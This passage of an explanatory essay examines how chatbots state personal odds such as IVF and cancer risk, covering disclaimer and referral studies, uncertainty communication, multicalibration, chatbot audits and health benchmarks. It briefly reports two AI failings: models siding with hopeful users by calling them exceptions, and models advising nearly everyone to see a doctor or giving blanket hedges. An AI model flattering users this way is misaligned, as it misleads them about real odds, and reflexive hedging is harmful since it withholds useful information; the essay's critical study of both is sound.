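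### "I am not a doctor"

Medical disclaimers are even more general. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the replies containing a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share was 26.3% for the only model from 2022, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

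*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) counted advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out. In July 2025, 97% of 908 replies from four models indicated that the user should consult a medical professional. Together, the two results suggest that chatbots had almost stopped describing their own limits but still advised nearly everyone to see a doctor. All these models are older than those of late 2026.

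Many of those referrals were sensible, because Reis used questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who hadn't yet seen anyone about them. The models also gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. But the raters judged that online advice was enough at first for 77 of the 227 questions, and three of the four models usually recommended a doctor for those too. A model's advice to see a doctor is therefore weak evidence that a particular user needs one.

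Neither study measured how disclaimers affect readers. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to the seriousness of the case and the question asked. The adaptation is the useful part, because "I am not a doctor" doesn't tell the woman whether 23% is too high or too low for her. A referral helps more if it includes a question she should ask, such as how women with her egg count do at her clinic.

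Published guidance from AI developers partly covers this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule of thumb that they should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and treats needless caveats as a fault. OpenAI's rule is more useful for a misfit warning, because it would exclude "your chances may be higher or lower" and allow "your age suggests 28, not 23". Anthropic's is better at discouraging habitual disclaimers. But both concern the model's confidence in its answer, and a model can be rightly confident in a published rate that describes the wrong group.

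### Ranges, trust and worry

A developer might worry that admitting any doubt will make people distrust the figure, but that seems to depend on how the chatbot expresses the doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

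| Version | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with the sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 was not statistically significant, but the sentence caused a fairly large loss of trust in the number. A second experiment confirmed this, although there the sentence didn't reduce trust in the source. In a survey of 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that giving a range around COVID-19 figures may slightly lower trust in the figures but not in their source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*).

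It can be reasonable to trust an uncertain number less. But the range showed that the unemployment estimate was probably within about 5% of the truth, which readers of the vague sentence couldn't know. "Your own chances may be higher or lower" is almost the same as that vague sentence, so it may reduce trust in a chatbot without giving the user any information. However, these experiments were about present facts, and people may react differently to a range around their own chance of cancer.

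Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates*, tested that situation with hypothetical results. They gave 240 adults aged 40 or over a personal estimate of their bowel cancer risk, either as one figure or with a confidence interval. The interval made people more worried, especially if they saw it as text instead of a picture or were less optimistic by nature. In a second experiment with fuller explanations, text and pictures had similar effects. In a separate experiment, Han, Klein and colleagues found that pictures showing the outcome itself as a matter of chance, particularly animated ones, made people feel less certain about their risk. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, such pictures don't seem to change how large people think the risk is.

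Some readers also find ranges confusing. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. A confidence interval confused the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while the more-educated groups generally wanted it included.

Extra worry is hard to justify if the range wouldn't affect the decision. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* observes that someone in chronic pain may be told that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of helping and still be quite certain that she wants it. She doesn't need a long explanation of why the range is so wide, though someone who would take the drug at 70% but not at 10% would need one.

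### People who feel unlike the average

Many people already believe that general figures don't apply to them. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. One reason was what they call uniqueness neglect, the concern that a machine is less able than a person to account for someone's particular circumstances. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. In a 2020 reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi stressed that people weigh this concern against others, such as cost and performance, and don't always reject AI.

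The concern disappeared when the care was for somebody else. People can't all be right that the machine suits others but not themselves, so this part of the resistance looks more like a bias than a judgement about the evidence. The concern also disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised. That should worry developers, because a chatbot could win people over by calling a national average "your personal chance".

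People also doubt figures that are tailored to them. In *Belief in numbers* (2013), Laura Scherer and colleagues gave 690 women estimates of their breast cancer risk based on their own details. Nearly 20% didn't believe the estimate, most often because they thought it didn't fully account for their personal and family history. Explaining the calculation made women more likely to accept that the estimate was personalised, but many still rejected the number.

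According to the University of Michigan's Rogel Cancer Center, some of the women who disagreed with their figure thought their family history made cancer more likely than the program had estimated, and others thought it made cancer less likely. A third of those who disagreed said the number just felt too high or too low.

Family history can be a good reason to doubt a figure, but only if the calculation left it out. If the calculation included it, a woman who adjusts the figure for it counts the same fact twice. A chatbot can prevent this by saying what the calculation included and left out: "This figure already includes your mother's cancer. It doesn't include your genetic test, and a harmful mutation would make your risk higher."

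### A warning that can go either way

A chatbot's warning that a rate may not fit can do harm if it leads someone to ignore bad odds. A man with a 5% chance of winning his lawsuit may hear "every case is different" as encouragement to spend his savings on it. A chatbot may also offer that encouragement unprompted, because models tend to side with their users, as Wang and colleagues found. If a user writes hopefully about her healthy diet and positive attitude, a model can easily call her an exception. Some people are exceptions, such as the professor with the broken leg, but a user's hope of being one isn't evidence that she is.

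Simple arithmetic limits how often a chatbot can give good news of this kind. Take the earlier example in which the chance of a baby from one cycle is 15% for the third of women aged 38 who have few eggs left, 30% for the rest and 25% overall. A correct warning moves the women with few eggs down by 10 points and the others up by 5, and across the whole group these changes cancel:

1/3 × (−10) + 2/3 × 5 = 0

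When a fact divides a group, the adjustments above and below the group's rate must cancel out, because that rate is the weighted average of the rates in its parts. Suppose 25 of every 100 women in a group will have a baby. If a chatbot told all of them that their chances were 5 points better than average, it would predict 30 babies for every 100 women instead of 25.

The women who use a chatbot may differ from the women in the table. If they are younger or healthier on average, the chatbot should usually warn them that the rate may be too low for them. When it does, it can name the fact that makes the difference, and someone can check that fact, whereas telling a woman "You sound like a fighter" gives her nothing that anyone has measured.

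A developer can check for one-sided warnings by reversing the fact. If the chatbot mentions a normal egg count because it raises a woman's chances, it should mention a low one just as readily. It should tell the man with the lawsuit about both the witness who strengthens his claim and the missing contract that weakens it, and estimate how much each changes his odds if anyone has measured it.

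## Testing whether a model's personal odds can be trusted

Reversing a fact can show that a chatbot's warnings are one-sided, but not whether its odds are right. Checking the odds requires comparing them with what happened to many people, because one person's outcome is very weak evidence.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she has a 20% chance of a baby from one cycle. Neither a birth nor a failed cycle would settle whether that was right, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The outcome would still be weak evidence. If another chatbot had told her 40%, a birth would double the odds that 40% was right rather than 20%, and a failed cycle would cut those odds by a quarter.

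With 100 women, the comparison becomes informative. There will usually be 12 to 28 births if each woman's chance is 20%, and 30 to 50 if it is 40%.

### Checking a model against many groups

Roth and Tolbert build their test on what data can show, which is the rate in a group. They call a model consistent with a group if its average prediction for the members is close to the share who have the outcome:

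|average prediction in S − observed rate in S| ≤ ε

Here S is the reference class and ε is the largest gap the tester will accept, such as 5 percentage points. A small group needs a larger ε because its observed rate is less certain.

A model can easily pass for one group, because giving everyone a 20% chance is consistent with any population in which 20% have the outcome. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore requires a model to be consistent with a list of groups at once. The groups can overlap, so the list might include 38-year-old women, women with few eggs left and the patients of one clinic. It can also include groups defined by the model's predictions, such as everyone given a 20% chance, which are the only groups that ordinary calibration checks.

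If a model's average prediction for a group differs from the group's actual rate, its developers can raise or lower each member's prediction by the gap. This may make the average for another group wrong, so they have to correct that too. But each correction of a large gap in a large group lowers the model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually end.

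This protection covers only the groups on the list. A model could be right on average for Black IVF patients and for patients with female partners, yet wrong for women in both groups. Developers can add those women as a group of their own, but they need outcomes from enough of them to measure the rate. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups on the list, but adding very rare groups increases it a lot.

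### When two models disagree

Equally accurate models can give the same person very different figures, as the ovarian-tumour models did. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. In 2023 Buchholz argued that neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, can sometimes avoid the reference class problem because they learn from many facts without picking up chance patterns. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate neural networks often give different predictions for the same people, which is strong evidence that they don't avoid the problem.

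Disagreement between models can be useful. Suppose two models each predict an average risk of 20% for 1,000 people, but one predicts a higher risk for the first half of the group and the other predicts a higher risk for the second half.

| People | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | Cases observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in the north | 10% (50 cases) | 30% (150 cases) | 52 (10.4%) |
| 500 in the south | 30% (150 cases) | 10% (50 cases) | 148 (29.6%) |
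| All 1,000 | 20% (200 cases) | 20% (200 cases) | 200 (20%) |

Both models predict the whole group's rate exactly, but B does so only because its errors in the two halves cancel. Within each half, B is off by almost 20 percentage points. Chance can't explain that, since the north had 52 cases and a true rate of 30% would usually produce between 130 and 170.

If B's developers subtract 19.6 percentage points from its predictions in the north and add 19.6 in the south, its squared error falls from 0.189 to 0.151, about the same as A's. Predicting 20% for everyone would have given an error of 0.160, so B's uncorrected predictions were less accurate than using the same figure for everyone.

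The two models could not both have been right, because their predictions for each half are 20 points apart, and any observed rate must be at least 10 points from one of them. The same reasoning works for any two models that often disagree by a wide margin. The tester groups people by which model gives them the higher figure. At least one group will be large, and at least one model will be clearly wrong about that group's rate.

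Roth and Tolbert worked with Scott Weinstein to develop a procedure that repeats this step until large disagreements are rare. For two fairly accurate models, with squared errors of at most 0.1, they estimate that about 34,000 records would be enough to bring the predictions within 5 points of each other for 95% of people. The estimate is rough because it leaves out constant factors. Recording more facts about each person doesn't increase the number of records needed.

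None of this settles the forecast for one woman. She may be among the remaining 5%, for whom the models can still disagree by any amount. Even if they agree, both may lack the fact that matters most. Suppose the northern half contains 250 people with a gene variant, 48 of whom have the outcome, and 250 without it, 4 of whom do. If neither model has data on the variant, both can predict about 10% for everyone in that half, although the rate is 19% for people with the variant and under 2% for those without it.

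Developers seldom find out whether a woman who asked their chatbot about IVF had a baby, so they would have to test the chatbot on existing patient records or follow up users who agree to take part.

### Auditing a chatbot

A chatbot can fail in ways that a fixed formula can't, such as answering the same question differently the next day. An audit could combine six tests.

| Test | Example | Failure it exposes |
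|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question in 20 new conversations | "I am 38, what are my chances with IVF?" | The figure varies by chance, as Fowler's heart grades did |
| Change a relevant fact | She is 42 instead of 38 | The chatbot ignores what she told it |
| Change an irrelevant fact | She sounds more hopeful | The figure depends on something that doesn't affect the rate |
| Change the population | A retired couple invests in Italy instead of the United States | The chatbot assumes one country for everybody |
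| Compare with the base rate | Score the chatbot's figures against the clinic's average | Its personal adjustments make the odds less accurate |
| Question the users afterwards | "25 of every 100 of whom?" | The reply didn't get the reference class across |

An auditor needs to combine the tests because a bad chatbot can pass some of them. A chatbot that answers 25% for everybody will pass when the auditor repeats the question or changes an irrelevant fact, but fail when the auditor changes a relevant one, such as age. Similarly, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models were mostly consistent in the words they chose to describe a probability, even when they chose badly.

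When a relevant fact changes, the auditor should check the size of the change in the model's estimate as well as its direction. In the CDC's figures, the birth rate per intended retrieval falls by about two thirds from the 38–40 age group to the over-40 group. If a chatbot lowers its estimate by only one percentage point for a woman of 42, the direction is right but the change is far too small.

A fact's relevance can depend on what else is known. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin didn't, so his race was no reason to think he was an attendant, even though most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were. An auditor should therefore choose a fact that makes no difference given the other details in the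 question.

The wording of a question can matter too. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) described 768 women to four older models and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. They also told the models how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm, using ratios from 1:20 to 20:1 and three different wordings. A model should call more women high-risk as missed cases become worse, and fewer as false alarms do. The answers shifted correctly in both directions for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording.

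The models' internal activity contained useful information about risk. Liu and colleagues could use it to rank the women about as well as standard statistical methods could, with an AUC of about 0.83. The models had trouble turning that information into a label that reflected how harmful each kind of error would be. This is a good reason to ask a chatbot for a probability instead of a label. A woman's dread of a missed diagnosis should affect what she does about a 10% risk, but not the 10% itself, so an auditor can add a sentence about her fears and check that the number doesn't change.

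To test whether a chatbot has a hidden default population, the auditor needs two places whose known rates differ. For the couple following the 4% rule, the chance of ruin was about five times as high in the data for 38 countries as in the US data. A chatbot that gives the American figure wherever the couple invests is using the US as its reference class, whether or not it says so. The auditor should also ask once without naming the country, to see whether the chatbot asks for it.

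Only the comparison with the base rate requires recorded outcomes, and it needs a lot of them. Suppose the base rate is 20%, and a chatbot correctly gives half the patients 10% and the others 30%. For an 80% chance of showing that this beats telling everyone 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed is roughly:

n = 31.4 × v / d²

Here d is the distance between the chatbot's figures and the base rate (0.10), and v is the average of p(1 − p) over the patients' true rates (0.15). The auditor needs about 470 patients, or about 2,000 if the chatbot can only separate patients at 15% from patients at 25%. Asking about the same 50 patients many times doesn't help, because the auditor still has only 50 outcomes.

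This is also the hardest test to pass. On the Turkish IVF records, two of the three chatbots did worse than the clinic's average.

Testing what users remember from a reply requires participants rather than patient records. After each person reads the reply, the auditor hides it and asks what group the figure described, what outcome it counted and over what period. A chatbot can name the right group and still fail if most readers remember only "25%". Ratings of how helpful or personal a reply seemed don't measure what readers remember.

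### What health benchmarks measure

Developers usually compare chatbots on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. The best-known one for health is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of similar design, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

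A language model judges which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is its total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible, with negative scores counted as zero. If the positive criteria are worth 20 points, and a reply earns 12 but loses 8 for a dangerous mistake, it scores 4/20, or 20%.

HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, two of which bear on personal odds. One covers whether the model asks for missing facts, and the other covers whether it expresses uncertainty appropriately. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, which reports tests of their company's own medical assistant. A user demanded the cause of a headache and refused to give more information. The assistant replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little, listed some possible causes and recommended seeing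 a professional. It earned all 10 points, 5 for hedging and 5 for answering and recommending professional advice.

That was a sensible reply to someone who had disclosed nothing. But a blanket hedge such as "everyone is different, so talk to your doctor" could also get full marks under criteria this general. *ExecRubrics* (2026) makes a related criticism of criteria such as "does not overstate certainty", which leave the judge to decide what counts as overstating.

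Few questions in health benchmarks are about odds. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks. Only 266 (1.4%) were mainly about risk or prognosis, including 44 of the 3,692 from HealthBench. Just 47 were about fertility. These counts are approximate, because a second model assigned the same detailed labels only 73% of the time. Even so, a model could answer every question about odds badly and lose little of its overall score.

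Benchmarks can also miss a wrong reference class. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in chatbot replies and scored each reply with and without the error. One type of error extended a finding from the group studied to a wider population. For example, evidence that a drug helps people with severe, treatment-resistant depression became a claim that it works for depression. The table shows how often the score changed.

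| Benchmark | Pairs of replies | Original scored higher | Same score | Reply with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 211 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| LiveMedBench | 319 | 9% | 83% | 8% |
| HealthBench Professional | 219 | 6% | 90% | 4% |

LiveMedBench uses recent cases from online medical discussions. HealthBench Professional consists of tasks for clinicians and has only about two criteria per task, compared with about 11 in HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover the fact that changed.

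Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged in 12 of 18 ratings that this type of error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so some of these errors may not have mattered much. Errors that chatbots make on their own may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. Even so, a criterion catches a wrong group only if its author specified the right one.

Newer work tests some of the skills involved. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores whether a model asks for the essential missing facts, giving credit even if the patient can't supply them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) penalises assistants that ask several questions at once or assume that a patient is worried. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), telling models to identify missing facts and state their assumptions raised the HealthBench Professional scores of all four models tested,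 so this benchmark rewards some of the right behaviour.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) checks the calibration of stated probabilities by comparing them with the benchmarks' reference answers, not with what happened to patients. A model could therefore match those answers perfectly and still give people the wrong odds.

As of late 2026, no major health benchmark appears to give a separate score for choosing the reference class or for warning how a rate may not fit, though individual criteria may touch on either. Such criteria would not be hard to write. These would suit the 38-year-old woman's question:

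| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the rate describes egg retrievals planned in the United States in 2020 by women aged 38 to 40 | +5 |
| Says that her age alone suggests a somewhat higher figure | +5 |
| Asks about her egg count, or says how a low one would change the figure | +3 |
| Gives the 40.2% rate per transfer as her chance from starting a cycle | −8 |

Under these criteria, "Your chance is 23%" scores no points, even if the reply adds that "everyone is different". A reply that names the group, adjusts for her age and mentions her egg count scores all 13. The criteria would have to change whenever the CDC published new rates, or the benchmark would penalise models for using the new rates.
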